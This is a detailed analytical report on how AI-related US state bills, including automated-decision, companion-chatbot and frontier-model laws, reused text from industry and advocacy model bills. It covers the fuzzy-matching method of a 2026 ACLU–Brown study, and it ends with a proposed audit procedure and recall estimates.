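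After the April hearing, Workday changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended" and blamed amendments to the bill, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Morse called the change "disappointing". Workday most likely objected to the new definition, although the duty to explain decisions would also have cost its customers money. By July, two of the groups that had signed the April letter, TechEquity Action and Legal Aid at Work, had moved the other way and supported the bill. The bill stalled on August 31, when state senator Thomas Umberg had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*.

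AB 2930 is thus a good example of industry drafting in its February version and a poor one in its August version.

### How the ACLU and Brown University searched

Pham and colleagues collected bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that contain at least one of about 50 AI terms. They included every bill that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision". Other bills needed at least four matches or a high ratio of matches to words. The team left "AI" by itself off the list because it is a word in Hawaiian and also appears in "AI/AN", an abbreviation for American Indian and Alaska Native. The search produced 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones. Many of these are texts no company would want to write, such as a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest.

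The team then shortened the 245 bills with more than 5,000 words. It kept the first 1,000 characters of each, plus 1,000 characters before and 2,000 after every AI term, which left an average of 23 percent of the words. This probably did little harm to the search for Workday's text, since "automated decision tool" is on the list of terms and sentences about such tools would usually be kept. It is riskier for the Lawyers' Committee's model, because the federal AI Civil Rights Act, which closely follows that model, calls the systems it regulates "covered algorithms", which is not on the list. A long state bill with the same vocabulary could have lost many of its matching sentences before the comparison began.

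The comparison itself works as follows:

1. A program splits each model bill into sentences and discards those with fewer than ten words.
2. It looks for each remaining sentence in each of the 1,804 bills.
3. It counts the sentence as found if its *partial ratio* with the bill's text is at least 80 percent.
4. It calls a bill "highly similar" to the model if it finds at least ten of the model's sentences.

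The partial ratio comes from RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing text. The library first defines a plain ratio between two pieces of text, *a* and *b*:

100 × (1 − *d* / (|*a*| + |*b*|))

Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions and deletions that turns *a* into *b*, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths in characters. Replacing a character counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The partial ratio compares the shorter text with only the best-matching stretch of the longer one. In the library's example, "this is a test" and "this is a test!" have a plain ratio of 96.6 and a partial ratio of 100.

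Ignoring the rest of the longer text is useful when a drafter has put a model's sentence inside a longer one, but it also hides additions. A bill that repeats a model's sentence word for word and then adds "except for employers with fewer than 500 workers" still scores 100.

The measure is also insensitive to the change that mattered most in California. The phrases "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision" and "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision" have 57 and 55 characters. Turning one into the other takes 20 insertions and deletions, so the plain ratio is 100 × (1 − 20/112), or about 82, and the partial ratio is slightly higher. Both are above the 80 percent cut-off, and full sentences containing the phrases would score higher still because they would share more words. Critics thought this change closed the loophole, but the program would treat the two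 versions as matching text.

When a text is longer than 64 characters, as most sentences in bills are, the library saves time by checking only some of the possible positions. It may miss the best fit and so report a score that is slightly too low.

### What the search found

The counts below are from Pham and colleagues' chart of highly similar bills.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
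|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Together these make 25 matches, or at most 1.4 percent of the 1,804 bills. The nine that match Workday's draft are 0.6 percent of the state bills. That share is small, but most of the bills are unrelated to the subject of Workday's draft. The team sorted the bills by vocabulary into seven overlapping groups. The largest were synthetic content, such as deepfakes, with 542 bills, and task forces, with 531. A group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems had 319 bills, 288 of them from the states. If all nine Workday matches belong to this group, they are about 3 percent of its state bills.

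Workday's text appeared only in state bills, with three in Illinois, two in California, and one each in New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington State. The Lawyers' Committee's model matched five bills in Congress, including the AI Civil Rights Act, as well as two each in Illinois, Massachusetts and New York and one in Washington State.

The four matches for ALEC's model came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, none of which had a match for either of the other models. The team suggests the number is low because the model is new. Utah's match may be a false positive, since the state's sandbox is older than ALEC's model.

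The matches with the Lawyers' Committee's model need similar caution, because some of its wording is common in federal privacy bills. Pham and colleagues quote definitions from the AI Civil Rights Act and from a separate 2024 privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. Both define personal information as information that is "linked or reasonably linkable, alone or in combination with other information," to a person or device. Their definitions of "process" also share a long list of verbs. This language probably came from earlier privacy proposals, and the drafters of a state privacy bill could have used the same sources. A bill with ten such sentences would count as highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model even if its drafters had never seen it. The matching rule does not discount common wording, so the ten-sentence requirement is the only safeguard against such matches.

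### Why Connecticut dropped out and Oklahoma came in

The search confirmed five of the six bills The Record had identified. The sixth, Connecticut's SB 2, had fewer than ten matching sentences. The software also found Oklahoma's HB 3835, the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act, which The Record had not mentioned. This shows the advantage of searching everything, since a reporter is likely to look first in states where lobbyists have testified or sponsors have issued press releases.

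*Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), the team's summary for Tech Policy Press, instead presents Oklahoma's bill as an addition to The Record's six, which would make seven. The full study is more reliable here because it says that SB 2 missed the threshold, and its chart shows no matching bill from Connecticut.

Missing the Connecticut bill is awkward for the study because Connecticut is one of the states where Workday's involvement is best documented. Maroney said he had received the model, and The Record found that key language in his bill matched it nearly word for word. A committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), runs to 59 pages and covers only systems "specifically developed and marketed", or substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in one.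 The study does not explain the low score beyond the threshold, but three features of its design may have contributed.

The test used only the latest text of each bill, and SB 2 changed repeatedly. By the time the state Senate passed it, one definition said "substantial factor" and the definition of a consequential decision had changed several times, according to *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation*, an account by the Connecticut business association CBIA. Each change may have removed a sentence that matched the model.

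SB 2 also uses a different term from Workday's draft, regulating a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" rather than an "automated decision tool". If a drafter copied a 150-character sentence that uses Workday's term twice and changed only that term, the plain ratio would fall to about 73, below the cut-off, because the new term is 17 characters longer and shares few letters in the same order. Replacing one defined term throughout a bill could therefore hide most of the sentences that a drafter had copied.

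The ten-sentence requirement probably mattered most, because even a perfect copy of the "controlling factor" clause provides only one of the ten sentences. Trimming is a less likely cause, since "artificial intelligence" appears so often in SB 2 that the program would have kept most of the text around it.

An earlier project at Brown might have handled a bill like SB 2 better, because it did not compare wording. For *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025), Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR) had people answer yes-or-no questions about 23 bills and the model bills, such as whether a bill requires impact assessments. The overlap between a bill and a model was the number of questions answered yes for both, divided by the number answered yes for at least one. If a bill has 40 yes answers, a model has 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30 ÷ 60, or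 50 percent. Many bills were closer to one model than to the others.

The center acknowledged that its 23 bills did not represent AI legislation as a whole and that it had few scorers, who could disagree. Shared answers are also weaker evidence of copying than shared sentences. The center has since expanded the project. According to CNTR (2026), the project's original aim included comparing different versions of the same bill, which would help with bills such as SB 2 and AB 2930.

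### How far the counts can be trusted

Pham and colleagues don't report precision or recall. They show how many sentences each model shares with the bills, which helps readers see where the threshold falls but not how many copies it excludes. Without precision and recall, the best available check is to compare their results with other people's lists.

The software found five of The Record's six bills, or 83 percent. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, cites an October 2024 presentation by CDT that counted "Workday bills" in at least 11 states. The six states where the software found bills are all among them, which suggests that it rarely flags an unrelated bill. But it found nothing in the other five (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Virginia and Vermont), so it found bills in only 55 percent of the states on this longer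 list.

This comparison is rough, because CDT was probably counting bills with the same approach as well as bills with the same sentences. The label "Workday bill" can also be loose. The union's guide lists Colorado among the states with Workday bills but also praises Colorado's 2024 AI Act as pro-worker legislation. The guide does not identify the Colorado bill it objects to, but if the two are the same, it presents one law as both based on Workday's template and a model for unions. The true number of bills that took text from Workday's draft is probably somewhere between the two counts.

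The totals for the three models are also hard to compare because the models differ in length, but the team used the same threshold of ten sentences for all of them. In proportion to length, this rule is more lenient for the Lawyers' Committee's model, which is longer, although the team describes it as stricter. If one model had 40 sentences and another had 200, a bill would have to take a quarter of the short model to count as similar, but only a twentieth of the long one. A longer model also has more sentences that could match by chance. The Lawyers' Committee's lead of 12 to 9 over Workday may therefore reflect the length of its model as much as its popularity with legislators.

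The dates also conflict. Six bills were either identified by both The Record and the software or added by the software, and all six come from 2024, going by The Record's dates and Oklahoma's 2024 session. Yet the study counts only five Workday matches for that year. New York's S 5641 probably explains the difference. Its number belongs to a two-year session that began in January 2023, so the team may have counted it under 2023 although the matching text appeared in a version from January 2024. If so, at least one of the three matches that seem to predate the public release of Workday's draft can't be used to tell which text came first.

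The study's biggest limitation is that it includes only three models. Only one is a company's draft, so the nine matches measure one company's reach. The Record reported that Microsoft and other technology companies had also offered legislators guidance in some states, and Shavers named several companies besides Workday as collaborators. Labor's side has more models too. According to CWA, an AFL-CIO affiliate committee had assembled a menu of model bills, and Consumer Reports was developing a stronger version of Colorado's act. The small set of models is not a fault in a study meant to show policy staff how to find copies of a bill they already know about, but it means that nobody can use the study to estimate industry's share of AI legislation.

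The ACLU also had a stake in the subject. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, which was explicitly based on the Lawyers' Committee's model, and its senior policy counsel, Cody Venzke, had criticized Workday's draft in The Record. The study discloses the endorsement and states that calling a text a model bill implies no judgment of its quality. The counts leave little room for bias because the matching is mechanical and anyone with the bills and the three models can repeat it, but the explanations leave more.

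Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and advocacy against Workday's model may have contributed to the fall from five matches in 2024 to one in early 2025. The ACLU was one of the advocates, so this explanation gives credit to the ACLU's own work. It may still be right, because legislators had good reason to avoid a template that newspapers had linked to a company facing a discrimination suit.

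But the fall could also reflect a change in vocabulary. When the team grouped bills by their words, Illinois's HB 5116 and Oklahoma's HB 3835 fell into a group dominated by "decision", "automate" and "tool". Bills introduced in Georgia, Maryland and Vermont in 2025 fell into another, dominated by "risk", "high", "deployer" and "developer", the terms of SB 2. If legislators moved from the first group's language to the second's, matches with Workday's draft would drop even where the substance stayed the same. Workday was still promoting its ideas in August 2024, when Laufer's slides recommended impact assessments and rules that match across states. Repeating the search with SB 2 as a fourth model would help separate the two explanations.

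## Chatbot and frontier AI bills copied between states in 2026

Pham and colleagues could search for Workday's text because a reporter had obtained the draft. Copying between states is harder to interpret. In 2026 legislators took wording from one another's bills on chatbots and the most advanced AI models, and industry may have contributed only a few clauses.

Chatbots drew more legislation than frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year, 53 percent of them from Democrats and 46 percent from Republicans. Twelve states had chatbot laws by September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) found that all 12 have the same basic structure, with a short set of rules that covers every user, such as telling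 people that they are talking to software, and a further set that protects minors.

Some of the similarity between bills comes from published laws and bills. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies three influential definitions of a companion chatbot, in California's SB 243, a 2025 New York law and the GUARD Act, a proposed federal law. Legislators can copy any of these without help from a company.

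### Six bills that resemble Oregon's

*Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, compared Oregon's SB 1546 with bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. These bills share the Oregon bill's structure, but Transformer found three differences that critics thought would protect companies. The table compares the final text of Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) with the introduced text of Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026).

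| | Oregon | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, raising emotional topics unprompted and keeping up personal conversations | Any publicly available program that primarily simulates human conversation |
| Chatbots inside other services | No general exemption | Exempt if the larger service is not itself a chatbot |
| Who can sue | Anyone the violation injures | The attorney general only |
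| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, plus penalties of up to $500,000 per operator |
| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | The operator has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty, and the minor has an account |

Every bill except Georgia's had the exemption for chatbots inside other services. According to Transformer, it could free companies such as Meta and Google from the rules, presumably because people often reach their chatbots through a messaging app or a search page.

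Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says the limits on lawsuits leave enforcement to officials who may lack money and staff. Companies have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims. Nebraska's cap on penalties is low for a large company, which would reach it after 500 violations at the minimum penalty.

Jaisimha called the narrow tests for whether a user is a minor a "technical loophole", because a company could suspect that a user is a child and still have no duty to act. Koustubh Bagchi, vice president of the trade group Chamber of Progress, objected that Hawaii's test could push companies into verifying ages or collecting more data about users. Google, which belongs to the group along with OpenAI, supported the Hawaii bill, so the industry did not have a single view of the clause.

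Transformer's list leaves out two differences. Nebraska's bill protects the developer of an AI model if another company builds an offending chatbot on it, which helps any company that licenses its models. But Nebraska's definition is much broader than Oregon's and covers general assistants that never act as companions, so the Nebraska text is not simply a weakened copy.

### Signs of a shared template

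Transformer called the exemptions new, as if the six states had added them to Oregon's text, but the dates do not support that reading. Arizona's bill appeared on January 15, according to LegiPlex's *House Bill 2311* (2026), and Nebraska's on January 21. Oregon's followed on February 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions* (2026), though its sponsors had filed it before the session, so the draft may be older. Oregon's drafters quite possibly started from a text with the exemptions and left them out.

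Nebraska's bill is much closer to Idaho's than to Oregon's. It contains a 40-word sentence that bars operators from programming a chatbot to present itself as professional mental health care. Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) contains the same sentence, except that it abbreviates "artificial intelligence" to "AI". Oregon's law has no such rule. The closest match between Oregon and Nebraska is a list of four kinds of statement that a chatbot must not make to minors, such as claims to be human. The items are in the same order but phrased differently.

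Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's model. Several details link it to Arizona's bill instead:

- Idaho's bill defines "visual depiction" but never uses the term, because its rule on sexual images refers to "visual material". Nebraska's bill uses the term that it defines. According to Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, the final Arizona bill also restricted "visual material", and senators had deleted a definition of "visual depiction". Arizona's bill therefore probably had the same leftover.
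- Idaho and Arizona make an operator liable for actual damages or penalties, whichever is greater. Nebraska allows both.
- Idaho and Arizona also prevent people from using the act to support a lawsuit under any other law. Nebraska's bill does not mention other laws.

Idaho's drafters could not have taken these features from Nebraska's introduced bill. They may have used Arizona's bill, or Idaho and Arizona may both have worked from a template that Nebraska's drafters corrected. However, Idaho and Nebraska both apply their ban on unpredictable rewards for minors if the operator has "reasonable certainty" about a user's age, while Arizona's ban applies only if the operator knows the age. This mixed pattern suggests a common template, although a handful of differences is weak evidence. Prototype synthesis, the method for rebuilding lost source texts, could produce a likely version of the template.

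Part of that template came from California. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) prints the wording of the California, Oregon and Washington laws side by side. California requires a disclosure when a reasonable person using a chatbot would be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human", and Nebraska's bill repeats those words. Software would correctly match the two texts, but the match is not evidence of who wrote Nebraska's exemptions.

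Google had said it supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Tim Hruza as testifying for the bill on Google's behalf on February 9, along with two business groups, and lists no opponents. At a hearing in Hawaii, a Google representative suggested changes to the bill's text. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role in drafting.

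Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply "full bill text and amendments" and then use other groups to suggest local support. Bagchi had not seen a model bill, but he described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it discusses individual provisions with lawmakers.

If Bagchi is right, similar exemptions would appear in many states without a complete template. His account does not easily explain a matching 40-word sentence or a leftover definition, which suggest that drafters shared a document. Connolly's account explains both, but a legislator sending a bill to a colleague in another state would also explain them. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the bills, such as emails or a sponsor's statement.

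### What became of the six bills

Five of the six bills became law in some form, but legislators rewrote several of them first.

Idaho's governor signed S 1297 on March 31, according to BillTrack50's *S1297* (2026).

A Nebraska committee voted 8 to 0 to advance LB 1185, a chatbot bill that Transformer had expected to die in committee. Legislators then enacted a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act as part of LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. LB 525 passed on April 10, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*, and the governor approved it four days later, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). A researcher who followed only LB 1185 would record a failure, and one who compared whole documents might also miss the match because the law combines the chatbot text with ten sections on agricultural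 data.

The Nebraska committee had also made small changes with large effects. It exempted customer service chatbots and changed "shall" to "may" in the attorney general's duty to enforce the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so this change made all enforcement optional.

Colorado's bill also became law, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026) shows. Murray reports in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates thought the final version did not go far enough. But legislators did add at least one substantial duty that was not in the introduced bill. Tobey and colleagues report that companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages.

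Georgia's bill changed more. Its original caption referred to "conversational AI services", according to LegiPlex's *Georgia Senate Bill SB540* (2026). The version that passed, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026), regulates "AI companion chatbots" and requires age verification in some circumstances. The original belonged to a family of bills that Google supported in other states, but CCIA, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto the Georgia bill in its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026). Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) announced on May 15 that he had signed it.

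Hawaii's bill lost its exemptions before it became law. A late House draft still used the template's term, "conversational artificial intelligence service" (Hawaii Legislature, 2026, *SB3001 HD3*). Negotiators from the two chambers then amended the bill again (Hawaii Legislature, 2026, *Conference Committee Rep*), and the governor reported signing it on July 14 (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*). Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's is the only one of the 12 chatbot laws with no exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

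Arizona's bill passed the Senate 28 to 0 and the House 35 to 20 in its final form, but the governor vetoed it on June 19. She objected that the bill stopped families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's power to act. Two of these objections concern the limits on lawsuits that Transformer had described in March.

### Frontier AI laws with nearly the same text

States copied even more heavily in their frontier model laws. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

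New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with California's (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*). Hochul and the sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

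| | New York bill, June 2025 | California law | New York law after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Public report before releasing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure to the state | No | No | Yes |
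| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The rewrite of New York's bill removed the ban on release and cut the penalties by 90 percent, but it added a reporting duty. New York's version remains stricter than California's on some points. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

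Industry clearly influenced this outcome. AI companies had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the changes. But the wording came from California's published law, so a search for copied text would show that New York's law relies heavily on California's and would find no sentence that a company had drafted for New York. It would also miss the most important change, the deletion of the ban.

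Illinois shows why the amount of copied text is a poor measure of industry's influence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three nearly identical. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which safety advocates had failed to get into either earlier law. OpenAI endorsed the bill and called the spread of such laws "reverse federalism", meaning that states set a national standard in place of Congress. A company may accept a new duty to get uniform wording across states.

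The Illinois law, SB 315, also has a misleading introduction date, which would lead a researcher to conclude that Illinois wrote the text first. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* dates the bill to January 2025, eight months before California's law, under the title "Business-Tech". That was probably a placeholder that legislators later filled with the AI text. Another bill, SB 3312, already had the law's current title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), it went back to a committee on May 22, 2026, the day after SB 315 moved to the other chamber. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

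When the rest of a bill reproduces a known law, small additions are a better place to look for signs of industry authorship than the copied text. In Illinois, SB 3312 and a House bill would also have exempted information about safety incidents from public-records requests, IAPP reports. Companies would benefit from that secrecy, but an attorney general might also want it so that developers report candidly, so the clause alone doesn't show that industry wrote it.

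### Models from advocacy groups, unions and ALEC

Chatbot bill templates can come from advocacy groups as well as companies. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, which would treat chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let attorneys general make safety rules. More than 70 organizations have endorsed it, and legislators in Arizona and Vermont have introduced bills based on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

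Arizona's legislature had one chatbot bill that Google supported and another from consumer groups. Software could find copied text in both, so a statewide count of copied bills would combine opposing interests. The consumer groups' bill would also be easier to identify, because the groups advertise it.

Advocacy groups can also contribute to legislation without publishing a model bill. The Transparency Coalition, whose cofounder criticized the six bills, provided policy and technical expertise on Washington's chatbot law, according to KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law*. That help may have included wording, but the article's description does not establish that it did. Similarly, Google's testimony in Nebraska does not establish that Google wrote the bill there.

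ALEC's model AI act would set up regulatory sandboxes, and union model bills mostly concern automated decisions at work, so neither is likely to match much of a chatbot bill. A single section could match, however. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Connecticut's SB 86, a chatbot bill, would also create a sandbox program. That section is worth comparing with ALEC's model and with Utah's older sandbox law.

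### Comparing provision by provision

A single label for a whole bill hides this kind of mixture. Colorado's bill, as introduced in Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), combines wording found in at least three other states:

| Provision in Colorado's bill | Closest wording in the other bills |
|---|---|
| Definition of a conversational AI service, with six exemptions | Nebraska |
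| Ban on unpredictable rewards for minors | Nebraska and Idaho |
| Definition of self-harm | Washington |
| Yearly report on referrals to crisis services | California |
| Ban on implying that a licensed doctor, lawyer, accountant or financial planner provides the answers | No close match; Nebraska and Idaho cover only mental health care |

A program that scored whole bills would probably pair Colorado's bill with Nebraska's and miss the reporting duty that makes Colorado's more demanding. A program that counted any shared wording might link Colorado's bill to California's and miss the exemptions.

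*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in chatbot bills into six groups: transparency, age checks and minors' access, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability and enforcement. To compare bills consistently, researchers could use these groups to record which duties each bill contains. They would need to add a group for scope, because the exemption for chatbots inside other services is part of a definition and fits none of the six.

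To find what a bill leaves out, a researcher has to take the closest related bill and list its provisions that have no counterpart in the first. For example, Nebraska's bill lacks any equivalent of Oregon's section on private lawsuits, as New York's amended law does of the ban in its earlier version.

Only New York's case is clearly a removal, because the order of the versions is known and the ban was in the earlier one. If Nebraska's text is older than Oregon's, Oregon's legislators added the right to sue, and nobody removed it from Nebraska's. Until the dates show which text came first, a researcher should record such a gap as a difference between the bills, not as a concession to industry.

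## Designing an audit of AI bills

To measure industry drafting, an auditor would need more model texts and more versions of each bill than Pham and colleagues had, along with records from outside the bills and people to read the matches. The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers and reporters have used separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### A proposed procedure

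1. Fix the question and the unit before searching. A workable question is what share of the bills that place duties on companies contain a provision that a company or trade group wrote. The unit is then the provision. Count companion bills and automatic reintroductions once.
2. Collect every version of every bill, including failed ones, and take the dates from the legislature's own site.
3. Gather model texts from companies, trade groups, unions, civil rights groups and think tanks, and note when each became public. Add the federal laws, technical standards and older state laws that drafters might have used.
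4. Compare every bill with every model text and with every other bill, using a low threshold, and record the matches by provision. Keep copied wording and similar meaning as separate results.
5. Have two people read each flagged pair of passages without knowing who wrote them.
6. Look for outside records on the matches that the readers confirm.
7. Ask the sponsors and companies to comment, then publish the passages side by side, with the code, the model texts and the pairs that the readers rejected.

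Gathering the model texts will probably take the most work, but reporters have a useful shortcut. Rui Kaneya of the Center for Public Integrity advised searching for highly technical phrases and then asking who is behind the bills that share them, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. He used this method on bills that let dealers sell used cars under a safety recall if they disclosed the recall somewhere in the sales documents. He found that a trade group, Automotive Trade Association Executives, had written the text and that legislators in 11 states had introduced versions of it. An auditor could do the same with an unusual definition that appears in several chatbot bills.

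A search in English will miss some bills. Puerto Rico's legislature has introduced over 20 AI-related bills, all in Spanish, as Pham and colleagues point out. They recommend using readers who know Spanish and software made for legal Spanish.

The readers should not know the source of a passage because it could affect their judgment. Someone who dislikes Workday may see a loophole in a sentence that would look harmless in a union's draft. The auditor can remove the names, show the two passages in random order, and mix in pairs that the software did not flag, so that readers can't assume every pair is a match. Some readers will still identify the source, since anyone who follows the subject will recognize "controlling factor". Readers can note when they recognize a passage, and the auditor can check whether they confirmed those pairs more often.

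Readers should start with the definitions, which Pham and colleagues say lobbyists often target. The study offers a way to rank them by drawing a bill's definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to every other defined term that its definition uses. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 federal bill, defines 60 terms, and 26 of the other definitions rely on "covered data". An exemption written into that definition would affect all 26, so a small difference in it can matter more than a large one in a term that no other definition uses.

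The network can also reveal copying. In the federal AI Civil Rights Act, the definition of "process" uses "personal data", which uses "de-identified data", which uses "process" again. Such loops are usually mistakes, so a state bill with the same loop would probably share a source with the federal one, even if its drafter had renamed the terms. Pham and colleagues suggest connecting the networks of several bills as future work.

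### Estimating what the search missed

To estimate the audit's recall, the auditor can read a random sample of the bills that the software did not flag.

Suppose the collection holds 1,800 bills. The software flags 60, and the readers confirm 45, so precision is 75 percent. The auditor then draws 300 of the 1,740 unflagged bills at random, and the readers find that 3 of them contain copied text. That is 1 percent of the sample, which gives an estimate of 17.4 missed bills among the 1,740. The estimated recall is 45 ÷ (45 + 17.4), or about 72 percent.

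This estimate is based on only three copies. The standard exact method for a proportion gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent for the true rate, which means the software missed between 4 and 50 copies. Recall, calculated before rounding those counts, is between 47 and 93 percent. The total number of copied bills could be from 49 to 95, and the audit should publish that range with its count. Each sampled bill represents nearly six unread ones, so one mistaken judgment would move the estimate by about six copies. Two people should therefore check every copy found in the sample.

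The readers also have to work without the matching program, because it would miss the same copies again. Without highlighted passages to check, a reader might need half an hour to compare one bill with the model bills. At that rate, 300 bills would take 150 hours.

An auditor learns more per hour of reading by sampling more heavily where copies are likely. Suppose that 150 of the unflagged bills scored just below the threshold. The auditor reads all of them and finds 14 copies, then reads 300 of the remaining 1,590 at random and finds none. By the same exact method, those 1,590 bills contain at most about 19 copies, so recall lies between 57 and 76 percent. The extra reading takes 75 hours, but it gives a much narrower range than the simple sample and 11 more confirmed copies to examine.

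The recall estimate does not cover bills copied from unpublished model bills. A handful of missed copies is also too few to show whether the software misses industry's text more often than other groups' text, though it probably does when industry's text is a short exemption. An auditor who wants to compare the two should use a larger sample and calculate recall separately for short and long passages.

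### Grading the findings

A yes-or-no verdict on industry drafting would treat a matching paragraph and a lobbyist's email as equal evidence. Four grades would keep them apart:

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shares text | Two readers agree that the provision repeats distinctive wording from an industry text, and the auditor finds no older law or standard that contains it | Oklahoma's HB 3835, which has at least ten sentences close to Workday's draft |
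| Follows an industry text | Dates, versions or copied errors also show that the industry text came first | Missouri's 2014 bill, which repeated a wrong citation from an ALEC model, if the audit counts ALEC as industry |
| Industry help acknowledged | The sponsor or the company says that the company contributed, without identifying the words | Washington's HB 1951, whose sponsor said he worked on it with Workday |
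| Industry drafting documented | An email, drafting file or specific statement shows that a company supplied the passage before it appeared in the bill | Amazon's clauses in Washington's biometric privacy law |

The grades apply to individual provisions. In Virginia's privacy law, for example, a passage that already appeared in Washington State's bill would not earn the top grade, because Amazon may have passed it on without writing it.

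A bill can have strong evidence of one kind and little of another. Connecticut's SB 2 had fewer than the required ten matching sentences, yet its sponsor said that Workday had sent him the model bill. The auditor should record both facts. Lobbying reports and testimony should not raise a grade by themselves.

A separate column should show whether the passage was still in the final text. For California's AB 2930, the "controlling factor" definition would be marked as present in April 2024 and gone by late June.

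The audit should then publish its total as a range. Suppose 28 of the 45 confirmed copies match industry texts, and documents establish that industry drafted 3 of them. Industry's share of the 1,800 bills is between 0.2 and 1.6 percent, before allowing for missed copies. If a trade group quoted the lower figure and its critics quoted the higher one, readers could see the evidence for each.

### Bill texts that software can read

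Much of an auditor's time would go into cleaning files. Pham and colleagues propose that legislatures agree on a common format. Drafting offices would keep writing in a word processor, using DOCX files with a fixed structure, and software would convert those files to XML, a format that labels each part of a document. The standard would cover four things:

- section types, such as definitions, requirements and enforcement
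- the way a bill defines a term
- separate marks for changes to existing law and for changes since the bill's last version
- links to other sections, other laws and government agencies

The separate marks would matter most for an audit because they would let software tell new exemptions from reprinted ones. The study also suggests tracking versions with a system such as Git, which programmers use to record changes to files, so that anyone could compare any two versions of a bill.

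Congress, California, Washington and Texas already publish bills in structured files, and states could adapt Congress's published labelling scheme, United States Legislative Markup. Even the congressional files leave out useful detail. Pham and colleagues rewrote part of the AI Civil Rights Act's file to show what they would add, including a label on each defined term wherever another definition uses it. The proposal's weak point is that it needs every drafting office to follow the structure consistently, and no one can require 50 legislatures to do so.

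### Rules that name the requester

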